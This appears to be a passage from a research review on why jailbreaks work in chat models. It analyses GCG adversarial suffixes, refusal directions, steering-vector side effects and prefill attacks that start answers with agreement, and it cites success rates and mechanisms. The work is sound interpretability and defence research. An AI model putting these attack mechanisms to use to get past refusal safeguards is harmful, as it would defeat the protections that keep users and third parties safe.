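The researchers compared GCG suffixes with other text added to a request: random words or characters, irrelevant facts, requests for a certain style, commands to start with a harmless phrase such as a greeting, and handwritten commands to comply. They used 30 harmful instructions and averaged the scores over the upper half of the layers. The GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds of text, including the handwritten jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the instruction's contribution nearly vanished. In one example, it had begun to fade by about layer 7, before the suffix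 became dominant after layer 15.

Suffixes with stronger dominance also tended to be more universal. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 across 350 suffixes on Gemma2 (layer 20) and 0.62 across 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B (layer 21). These correlations are moderate, but the most universal suffixes all had unusually high dominance. The relationship also held among attacks that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of the model complying.

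In a final experiment, the researchers weakened the mechanism by reducing the contributions of the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the chat-template tokens to a tenth. They chose the test set so that 60% of the attacks succeeded before this change. Weakening the links lowered the success rate to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on a broad knowledge test fell by no more than one point. The procedure doesn't use any information about which tokens belong to a suffix.

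#### What dominance leaves open

The dominance score measures the size of a suffix's contribution, not its content, so a suffix could fill the final tokens with malice, permission or noise and get the same score. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the directions involved to future work, but they did find that universality also rises with the suffix's contribution along one fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks. Successful suffixes therefore seem to share something besides a large contribution. Because this direction comes from comparing compliance with refusal, the simplest interpretation is that it indicates a loss of refusal.

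An optimized string can also succeed without drawing attention away from the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimized strings to go before or after the request on five open models. On Llama-2-7B, the prefixes worked on 35% of requests and the suffixes on 40%. In successful suffix attacks, the later layers attended mostly to the suffix, much as in the earlier studies. But in successful prefix attacks, attention at most layers stayed on the harmful request even though the model complied.

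The order of the tokens may explain the difference. In a chat model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix can't change how the model processes the request, only how much later tokens draw on it. A string placed before the request can change that processing, and later tokens that attend to the request may then pick up the string's influence. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the opening of the answer, not from the chat-template tokens, and attention weights are not the same as contributions, so their result doesn't contradict the dominance findings. It does mean that a general theory of these attacks can't rest on distraction alone. Eddoubi and colleagues suggest measuring refusal directions as well as attention.

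### Which suffixes carry over to other requests

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times, with different random starts, on each of the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. This produced 10,000 suffixes for each of Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They then tried the suffixes on requests other than the ones they were optimized for. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched a human checker's in 98.65% of 2,000 sampled cases.

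Suffixes often succeeded on Qwen but rarely on Llama 3.2. Some requests could be jailbroken with many different suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Other suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on different ones. A suffix like that is unlikely to contain an encoded version of its original request, or at least that is not what makes it work.

The researchers tested more systematically whether a suffix transfers better between requests with similar meanings. They measured similarity with the attacked model's internal vectors and, separately, with a model built to compare sentences. For each attacked model, they fitted a logistic regression to 990,000 combinations of a suffix, the request it came from and a new request. The regression allowed for some requests being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being stronger. The share of variation explained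 by similarity, called the marginal R², was between 0.000 and 0.048. Including the differences between individual requests and suffixes raised the total share explained to between 0.61 and 0.79.

Similarity can have an effect even when R² is small. When the researchers measured it with the attacked model's own vectors, an increase of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of success on Qwen and Llama 2. With the separate sentence model, the same increase raised the odds by only about a quarter on Qwen and a fifth on Llama 2. The attacked model's vectors contain more than the meaning of a sentence, and two requests might have similar vectors because the model is about equally likely to refuse both. Some of the apparent effect of meaning could therefore come from the model's tendency to refuse.

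#### Refusal connectivity, suffix push and orthogonal shift

The other possible predictors come from the refusal direction, computed by the same method as before. Let $r$ be this direction, $a$ the residual stream at the end of a request without a suffix, and $a_s$ the residual stream with the suffix added. Ball and colleagues define three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity, $a \cdot r$, is the strength of the refusal signal before any attack.
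- Suffix push, $a \cdot r - a_s \cdot r$, is the amount by which the suffix lowers that signal.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of $a_s - a$ that is at right angles to $r$. It covers every other change that the suffix makes at that point.

In the earlier illustration with two numbers, a harmful request had a harm reading of 4 and a refusal signal of 3. A suffix that moves the request from (4, 3) to (4, 0) has a push of 3 and no orthogonal shift. A suffix that moves it to (1, 0) also has a push of 3, but it has an orthogonal shift of 3 as well, because the harm reading falls from 4 to 1.

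The table shows the results of a regression on all three quantities and their interactions. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when the quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their average. All are statistically significant except the one for refusal connectivity in Llama 3.2. For comparison, the last row shows how much similarity of meaning explained on its own when measured with the model's own vectors.

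| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Marginal R², refusal measures together | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |
| Marginal R², similarity of meaning alone | 0.048 | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.008 |

Suffix push has the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where the initial strength of the refusal signal matters more. A coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds of success by about 21, and one of 1.06 multiplies them by about 3. Adding similarity of meaning to this regression hardly changed the share of variation explained.

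When tested alone, refusal connectivity predicted jailbreak success only in Vicuna. In Qwen and Llama 2, it became important once the regression also included the push. This may be because the refusal signal that remains after the attack equals the connectivity minus the push. For a given push, a request that starts with a stronger signal has more left afterward, so it is harder to jailbreak. The results are consistent with the remaining signal largely determining whether the model refuses.

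The same pattern appeared when Ball and colleagues tested suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen. Suffixes succeeded more often when they caused a larger push within Qwen, and less often when the initial refusal signal was stronger. Hardly any suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2, and no relationship was significant in that direction. Suffixes made for one model can therefore sometimes lower another's refusal signal, although the researchers had only 9,900 combinations for each comparison.

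### Does this favour suppression over a harmful mode?

Meaning plays only a weak role, which is good evidence for the first premise, that the input contains no particular request. A suffix that carried a goal should work best on requests close to that goal. *AnchorRep* (2026) adds evidence from a defence that changes a model's internal representations. The defence blocked suffixes equally well whether they were transferred to a request in the same category of harm or a different one. If the suffixes had depended on the category, one would expect some difference.

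However, every request in these experiments was harmful. Requests for malware and defamation differ in topic, but a safety-trained model refuses both. The experiments show that the suffixes' effect depends little on the topic of the harm, but they cannot show whether it depends on the request being harmful at all. The harmful-mode and refusal-suppression hypotheses make opposite predictions about this.

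Measurements of refusal better separate those two explanations. The fall in the refusal signal predicts attack success well in three of the four models and moderately in the fourth. All other internal changes combined predict much less once the regression includes that fall, and in Vicuna and Llama 2 larger changes of this kind are associated with slightly less success. If a suffix put the model into a harmful mode that overrode refusal, the refusal signal could stay high in successful attacks, and the other internal changes should predict success.

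*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contains a small experiment that fits the same interpretation. It optimized one suffix to suppress refusal on 22 harmful requests from different categories, using Gemma-2-2B. Answers to 21 of the 22 requests no longer contained the usual refusal phrases, but a classifier found only 10 of the answers harmful. On 22 new requests, the figures were 14 and 7. About half of the answers without a refusal were thus not harmful, as one would expect if the suffix only suppressed refusal and did not itself make the answers harmful. Some of them may also have been incoherent. The suffix produced no harmful answers on the larger Gemma-2-9B.

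Ben-Tov and colleagues attached their suffixes to benign instructions and found that the suffixes dominated the chat-template tokens to an unusual degree there too. But they report only the dominance scores, not what the model wrote. The harmless-request test requires the model's responses, so a firmer conclusion would need an experiment that reports them.

#### Evidence of a shift toward harm

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) make the best case for a harmful mode in text attacks. They had language models write roughly two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as compassion and cruelty, and computed a difference of means for each pair. They then made a GCG suffix for each of 620 harmful requests on three models and looked for the concepts that moved most at the last token before the answer. In all three models, the suffixes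 moved the internal state toward the unsafe side of many pairs.

In Qwen3-8B, the ten pairs with the largest shifts all contrast refusing, resisting or stopping something unsafe with going along with it. A model that had merely lost its refusal would show the same shifts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest shifts were toward gaming the system that evaluates the model and toward pursuing a substitute for the true objective. Others were toward ignoring people who are not in the conversation and agreeing with users under pressure. These look more like general bad character than an absence of refusal. But the list also includes shifts from inclusive to exclusive design and from guilt to innocence, which are hard to read as parts of a plan to do harm.

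The concept vectors also overlap. In each model, a single axis that roughly separates good from bad accounts for nearly a quarter of the variation among them, so one internal change can register as a change in dozens of concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a large reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Their comparison of concepts did not include random suffixes, which Arditi and colleagues had used to separate the effect of an attack from the effect of adding any text.

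Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. They moved the model's state back toward the safe side of the five pairs that had shifted most. On a scale from 0 to 1, this lowered the average harmfulness of Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.527 to 0.079, while steering by the same amount in random directions lowered it to 0.377. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. Gemma-2-9B barely changed, but the attacks had rarely worked on it. The same steering caused the models to refuse at most 0.6% of harmless instructions.

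If these directions represented only refusal, adding them should have made the models refuse harmless instructions too, as the refusal direction did in the earlier work. But the earlier intervention was stronger, because it added its vector at every token position, while this one changed only the last token before the answer. The weaker intervention might therefore be enough to restore refusal of a harmful request but not to make the model refuse a harmless one.

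The researchers also steered the models toward the unsafe side while giving them harmless instructions. At least 95% of the answers were substantive at every steering strength. But the judge only sorted them into refusals, statements of inability, requests for clarification and substantive answers, so a malicious answer would have counted as substantive. Scoring the same answers for harm would show whether the suffixes' most prominent internal effects amount to a harmful disposition.

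### Low universality and mixed directions

If suffixes carried a general harmfulness that attaches to any request, a suffix should work on most requests, but most suffixes do not. In the regressions by Ball and colleagues, a suffix that is average in every respect, added to an equally average request, has about a 3% chance of succeeding on Qwen and little more than a 0.1% chance on Llama 3.2. These figures are consistent with refusal suppression, because a suffix that pushes only weakly against refusal will work only on requests the model was already close to answering. A harmful mode could also vary in strength, but that alone would not explain why, at any given push, requests with a weak refusal signal are easier to jailbreak in three of the four models.

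Tested alone, orthogonal shift predicted success in all four models, strongly in Llama 2 and hardly at all in Vicuna. Its effect shrinks or reverses when the regression also includes push, presumably because suffixes that change the model a great deal tend to change it in both ways. The effect is still positive in Qwen and Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift also measures only the size of a change, so a move toward malice counts the same as an equally large move toward formal prose. One particular direction within the shift could therefore matter even if the coefficient for the total is small.

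The doubt about whether a refusal direction also represents harm applies to the push as well. Ball and colleagues describe the vector as the model's "internal representation of harmfulness". If that is even partly right, a suffix with a large push may be causing the model to represent the request as harmless, rather than removing the refusal and leaving the judgement of harm intact. The model that declined to discuss yoga because yoga is dangerous suggests that the vector may contain a little of both refusal and harmfulness. When the two directions are measured separately, they can be nearly at right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in the reasoning model GPT-OSS.

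Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that a model's harm and refusal signals can be distinct and still weaken together. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal vector into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers looked for features that influence refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They classed features that mattered for all seven types of harm they tested as refusal features, and those that mattered for only some types as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. The harm features therefore contribute to the refusal signal, and a fall in that signal can start in either set of features.

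Yeo and colleagues also measured jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. When these succeeded, the refusal features fell by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama, while the harm features fell by 49% and 10%. The disguised requests therefore reduced the refusal features more than the harm features in both models, though both fell substantially in Gemma. Readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Yeo and colleagues could not extend the comparison to unintelligible suffixes because GCG was ineffective on both models in their experiments. Ben-Tov and colleagues got GCG to work on chat versions of these models, so the measurement should be possible.

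Finally, one direction may be too few to capture refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* built a refusal direction that was almost at right angles to the direction for harm, but it predicted poorly which prompts the model would refuse, scoring 0.648 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single direction at any layer reached 0.727, and using the whole internal vector added about 0.12 to that. These figures come from attacks that write the start of the model's answer, where refusal may behave differently. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several refusal directions, some concerned with safety and others with requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Their effects are nearly identical under strong steering and can be told apart only at moderate strengths. If refusal is spread across several directions, some of what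 Ball and colleagues count as orthogonal shift could be refusal too, and the push would understate how much of a suffix's success comes from suppressing refusal.

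## Inputs and vectors that weaken refusal without harmful content

The suffixes in the previous section lowered the refusal signal, but attackers had optimized nearly all of them on harmful requests. That leaves open whether an input must carry harmfulness to work. If it must, harmless material should work poorly as a jailbreak.

Researchers had a similar dispute about image classifiers years before anyone attacked a chat model. They asked whether the faint patterns that fool a classifier are noise that exploits a flaw in the network or contain real features of the class the network reports.

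### Noise or features in image classifiers

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one faint pattern can change a classifier's label for most photographs. The researchers computed such patterns for six networks and tested them on 50,000 images not used to compute them. Depending on the network, the label changed for 78 to 94% of the images. The pattern computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks. Most of the altered images received one of a few "dominant labels", which the researchers had not chosen in advance.

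Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that perturbations made for single images contain real information. For a problem with two labels, $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation $\delta$ can reverse the correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] < 0$$

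To show that classifiers rely on such features, they altered each picture in a training set slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still scored 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained information about the target class that also holds for ordinary pictures.

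According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), researchers who initially doubted these results later replicated and extended them. The interpretation is still open to dispute. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the original study tested usefulness only in supervised classification, and that a real feature should also be useful to models that learn in other ways.

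If the features view applied to chat models, it would support the second premise. An adversarial image could then contain real traces of harmful text that people cannot see. However, universal perturbations fit this view less well than perturbations made for one image. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds on ten groups of ImageNet classes. Training on image-specific perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, compared with 23.2% for universal ones. Accuracy tended to fall as each perturbation had to work on more images, with 34.3% for 16 images and 19.1% for 256.

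Oddly, the universal perturbations looked more meaningful. Park and colleagues magnified them and could make out birds, dog heads and the outlines of cars. An input can therefore look like its target to a person and still contain little of the information that normally goes with that target.

#### A correlation test for dominance

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) asked whether the picture or the perturbation determines the classifier's response. They recorded the classifier's scores for all classes on the picture alone, the perturbation alone and their sum. They calculated how closely the scores for the sum correlated with each of the other two sets. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

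As a check, Zhang and colleagues added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the classifier gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the sum's scores. When they added a universal perturbation aimed at a chosen class to a picture, the sum's scores followed the perturbation's and had almost no correlation with the picture's. They concluded that the perturbation supplies the features and the picture acts as noise. Image-specific perturbations, by contrast, looked like noise to the classifier on their own and formed the target's features only when combined with their picture.

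The researchers also made universal perturbations from unrelated photographs, and these worked about as well as ones made from the classifier's own training images. The background images could therefore be replaced, but the perturbations still depended on the target class.

#### Interference between unrelated features

Another explanation needs no features of the target at all. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for these features cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Normally this interference is small. An attacker can activate many unrelated features at once, each by a small amount $\delta_i$. If feature $i$ overlaps with the target by $\epsilon_i$, the target changes by

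$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i$$

In the earlier illustration, a harmful request had a refusal signal of 3. Suppose 100 features unrelated to safety each overlap with the refusal direction by −0.03. An input that activates each of them by one unit would lower the signal by 3, to zero, without containing anything about harm or refusal.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, so the features overlapped. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody can measure or control the overlap there. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the internal vectors of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less overlap. They do not claim that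 overlap is the only cause of adversarial examples.

### Suffixes derived from harmless answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, applied the features view to chat models. They had a model answer 1,000 harmless prompts in a fixed format, either as poems or as a series of points. They then used GPT-4 to remove prompt-answer pairs that were harmful or of poor quality, and used each remaining collection to derive suffixes that induce its format.

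They added these suffixes to 500 harmless prompts, where people judged whether the format appeared, and to 520 harmful requests, where GPT-4-turbo judged whether the model complied. Some suffixes consisted of ordinary tokens, and others were vectors fed directly into the model, which no user could type. For comparison, they also derived suffixes from 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

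| Source and kind of suffix | Llama 2, format appears | Llama 2, harmful answers | Mistral, format appears | Mistral, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, tokens | 87.2 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Points, tokens | 86.8 | 67.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Harmful answers, tokens | – | 77.8 | – | 92.3 |
| Poems, vectors | 94.2 | 3.8 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| Points, vectors | 98.4 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Harmful answers, vectors | – | 100 | – | 100 |

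The Llama 2 results are more informative than the Mistral results, because Zhao and colleagues describe Mistral as weakly aligned and their main results omit its rate of harmful answers without a suffix. On Llama 2, the suffix for point-by-point answers broke refusal in about two thirds of cases with tokens and in nearly all cases with vectors. Harmful source material increased the success rate by 10 points with tokens and by less than one point with vectors. These differences may overstate the benefit of harmful material, because the researchers chose the harmful-data suffixes by how well they performed as jailbreaks.

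The poem suffix is a valuable control because it came from equally harmless material and induced its format about as reliably, but left Llama 2's refusals almost intact. So a strong effect on style is not enough to break refusal. Perhaps a list of points commits the model to answering in a way that verse does not, but the experiment does not establish this. Although the material was harmless, every answer in both collections did what its prompt asked, so a suffix could have acquired a general tendency to comply along with the format. That tendency would be a kind of permission, which the second premise distinguishes from harmfulness.

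Zhao and colleagues also added the suffixes from harmful data to harmless prompts. This resembles the harmless-request test, but they were looking for recognizable styles and did not score the answers for harm. One suffix produced answers with programming content, another produced repetitive answers, and many had no recognizable effect. A general harmful mode should have produced more sinister answers, but a proper test would need harm scores.

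#### What the correlations show

To explain the difference between the two formats, Zhao and colleagues adapted the correlation test from image classifiers. They recorded the model's last internal vector before the answer for the prompt alone ($H_p$), the suffix alone ($H_s$) and the two together ($H_{p+s}$). They then compared two correlations:

$$\text{corr}(H_p,\,H_{p+s}) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{corr}(H_s,\,H_{p+s})$$

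The prompt is dominant if the combined vector resembles the prompt's vector more closely than the suffix's, and otherwise the suffix is dominant. With the poem suffix in vector form on Llama 2, the combined vector had a correlation of 0.95 with the prompt. With the structure suffix, it correlated more strongly with the suffix (0.78) than with the prompt. A row of exclamation marks, used as a meaningless control, had almost no correlation with the combined vector.

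This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that universal suffixes dominate the context, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The model computes next-token probabilities directly from this last vector. It refuses the harmful prompt both alone and with the poem suffix, so the two vectors should be similar simply because the model is about to write similar words. When the structure suffix makes the model comply, the similarity should fall because the model is about to write different words. The correlations may therefore describe the attack's success instead of explaining it. Measurements at earlier layers, or among failed attacks, would help separate these possibilities.

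No other group appears to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026, so the result depends on one study of older open models. Its clearest case is one format on Llama 2. Later evidence shows that steering, a different method, can also weaken refusal without any harmful request or text.

### Safety side effects of ordinary steering vectors

Developers use steering vectors to adjust a model's traits, for example to reduce flattery. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether these vectors also affect safety. They computed vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness from pairs of prompts that differed only in the letter of the chosen answer. They added the vectors to Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the models' answers to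 100 harmful requests.

On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The researchers also placed the requests in two handwritten templates, one that forbade the usual refusal phrases and one that prescribed an opening sentence. With these templates, steering often raised the rate by more than 30 points, though its effects ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase. A trait vector that has little effect on its own can thus still make the model much easier to attack by other means.

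Steering models toward self-awareness or sycophancy made them more compliant with harmful requests, while steering them toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less compliant and made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests as well. These results don't fit the harmful-mode explanation, under which we would expect vectors for nasty traits to weaken refusal the most.

The angle between a trait vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect on attack success much better. Under the template with the prescribed opening, it explained 85 to 91% of the variation in this effect in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed away from refusal weakened safety, and those that pointed toward it strengthened safety. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, the angle explained only 2% of the variation.

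Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. The side effect typically shrank by only 15 to 25%, though it should have disappeared if that part caused all of it. The researchers suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers restore the part they removed. Another possibility is that any large enough disturbance makes refusal less reliable. The main experiments cannot rule this out because they compared trait vectors with no steering, but not with random vectors of the same size.

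#### Separating the safety cost from the trait

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove. For each case, they optimized one direction so that removing it would restore refusal while preserving the trait and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness on three models. The seven attack settings included plain requests, handwritten templates and GCG suffixes. They did not use GCG or two other automated attacks during optimization. The table shows average attack success rates in percent at the standard steering strength.

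| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original trait vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Trait vector without the refusal direction | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Trait vector without the learned direction | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of the added risk. The vectors' effect on the trait was, on average, 105% of its original size in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama. False refusals rose by at most about four points on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and hardly at all on ordinary ones.

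The loss of safety is therefore largely separable from the trait, which is hard to explain if refusal weakens because of the trait's meaning. But the separation is imperfect. Both Qwen models became safer with the corrected vectors than without any steering, so those vectors must themselves strengthen refusal somewhat, which the optimization rewarded. When Li and Kasneci stopped requiring the optimization to preserve the trait, the trait's effect on Llama reversed.

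In most of the attack settings, steering Llama strongly toward a trait made it less safe, and so did steering it equally strongly away from that trait. The angle to a single refusal direction does not easily explain this. Under AutoDAN, an automated attack that writes readable prompts, the success rate rose by 29.9 points in one direction and by 23.6 in the other. If the trait had been responsible, reversing it should have reversed the effect, so the pattern is closer to what a general disturbance would produce. Li and Kasneci cite three further studies from 2026 in which steering made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, so the problem is probably not specific to their vectors.

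### Universal suffixes for a model with fixed answers

An adversarial input can also work across many tasks in a model that has nothing to refuse. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) studies Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that writes no text. A developer gives it a question with fixed answer options, such as whether a news article is about sports, and it returns a probability for each option. The researchers looked for suffixes that would change a correct, confident "yes" to "no" when added to a document. They excluded words related to the question's subject from the suffixes, so the correct answer stayed the same.

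They found one suffix for each of nine collections of documents and tested it on documents not used in the search. In the main test, the suffixes changed 114 of 264 answers, while a short neutral note changed none. Some suffixes also worked on other questions. One from a question about computer science papers changed 90 to 100% of the answers in five other collections, including answers about sports news and chemistry patents. These tasks involved no harmful content, so a general harmfulness can't explain the suffix's success across them, though similar success in a chat model might be taken as evidence of one.

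Jev might have obeyed the suffixes as instructions. To test this, Liu and colleagues added a warning to the developer's question, telling the model to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it. In a repeat of the main test, the suffixes changed 122 of 264 answers without the warning and 155 with it. Ordinary injected commands, such as an order to give a particular answer, had changed no answers in 10,240 comparisons.

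The total combines opposite effects. The warning reduced the number of changed answers from 42 to 7 on four collections, but raised it from 80 to 148 out of 150 on the other five. The researchers traced the increase to words that the warning shared with the suffixes. When they deleted one such word from the suffixes for three collections, the suffixes stopped working. Adding the warning made them work again on 19 to 30 of the 30 documents in each collection, evidently because it supplied the missing word.

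Other tests also suggest that the model was not obeying an instruction. Shuffling the tokens of a suffix eliminated its effect. On the five collections where the warning backfired, the suffixes changed no answers when the same question appeared as a choice between named options. A model following an instruction in the document should have followed it in both formats. Liu and colleagues conclude that the suffixes act as surface patterns, which the model treats as evidence about the answer.

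However, these suffixes did contain relevant content. Eight of the nine included a word for the negative answer, and swapping that word for its opposite reduced the share of changed answers from 46% to 3%. The study provides no direct evidence about refusal, but it shows that one input can work on unrelated tasks without a goal, harmful material or the model obeying it, as the generic-conditioning explanation requires.

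### Whether harmful source material works differently

Inputs and vectors can weaken refusal without harmful content. The point-by-point suffix is the most direct evidence of this, and the trait vectors support it in newer models. The fact that a universal input makes a model comply with harmful requests therefore does not establish the second premise, since an input with no harmful source material can do the same.

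A defender of the harmful-mode explanation can reply that this does not show how inputs optimized on harmful text work, because refusal may have many weaknesses, and how an attack exploits one is little evidence of how an attack exploits another. Qi and colleagues optimized their image on derogatory sentences, not on cooperative answers in a tidy format, and it made the model more abusive as well as more compliant. Research on emergent misalignment also shows that harmful training examples can change a model's behaviour broadly in ways that comparable harmless examples do not.

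The correlation test gives the reply some further support. When Zhao and colleagues used vector suffixes derived from harmful data, the combined state had a correlation above 0.8 with the suffix and below 0.3 with the prompt. When the suffixes came from harmless data, the prompt still had considerable influence. The harmful data may therefore have produced a different kind of effect, but the correlations are equally consistent with a stronger version of the same effect. A larger influence from the suffix also does not fit easily with the third premise, which requires enough of the request to survive for the model to answer it.

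A better comparison would run the harmless-request test on the two vector suffixes that broke Llama 2's refusals almost equally often, one made from point-by-point answers and the other from harmful answers. If only the second suffix produced harmful advice, the harmful answers would have contributed something beyond the loss of refusal.

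## Answers that begin with agreement

Nobody can read the suffixes derived from harmless answers, so there is some doubt about what they contain. A simpler test is to write the start of the model's answer. Some developer interfaces, and any software that runs an open model, let a user write these first words, usually called a prefill, and the model continues from there. If the prefill is a few words of agreement, many models will answer a harmful request that they would otherwise have refused.

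A prefill differs from the adversarial inputs discussed so far because nobody has to optimize it and it sits in the model's answer instead of the user's message. But a single prefill also works on many different requests. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) began the answers to 572 harmful requests with the same opening, which promised instructions and started a numbered list. Its words contain no goal or harm, since they would also suit a request for a recipe. On Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, attack success rose from at most 10% to between 54 and 89%, depending on the model and the set of requests.

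### Why the opening matters so much

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early explanation, which they call competing objectives. An attacker can make a chat model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The researchers added an instruction to each harmful request telling the model to begin with an agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model tends to follow it. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in the model's pretraining text, so the model continues with an answer.

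GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 requests (about seven) under this attack, compared with 3% (about one) without it. When the prescribed opening was "Hello!", the figure was 6% (about two), so what the opening said mattered. Claude v1.3 refused all 32 requests in every condition. A model can also decline to write the prescribed opening, which it cannot do when the opening is prefilled.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the weakness to what safety training changes. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which have only learned to predict text. They ran the same harmful answers through both versions of each model and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at every token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

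A little arithmetic shows why this can look like safety. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Then

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The second factor, the probability of continuing the answer once it has begun, may remain near 1. A prefill supplies $h_1$, so only the second factor remains. Ordinary training gives a developer little reason to lower it. People who write example answers for training do not start with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that always begins with a refusal never receives a penalty for what it would have written after a different start.

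The same researchers tried the reverse by starting the base models' answers with a refusal. Without any prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, and the Gemma base model to 85%. With different refusal openings, the rates fell to between 2% and 16% for Llama and between 1% and 14% for Gemma. These models had no safety training, so the rates fell because the models continued the refusal they were given, not because of a safety mechanism.

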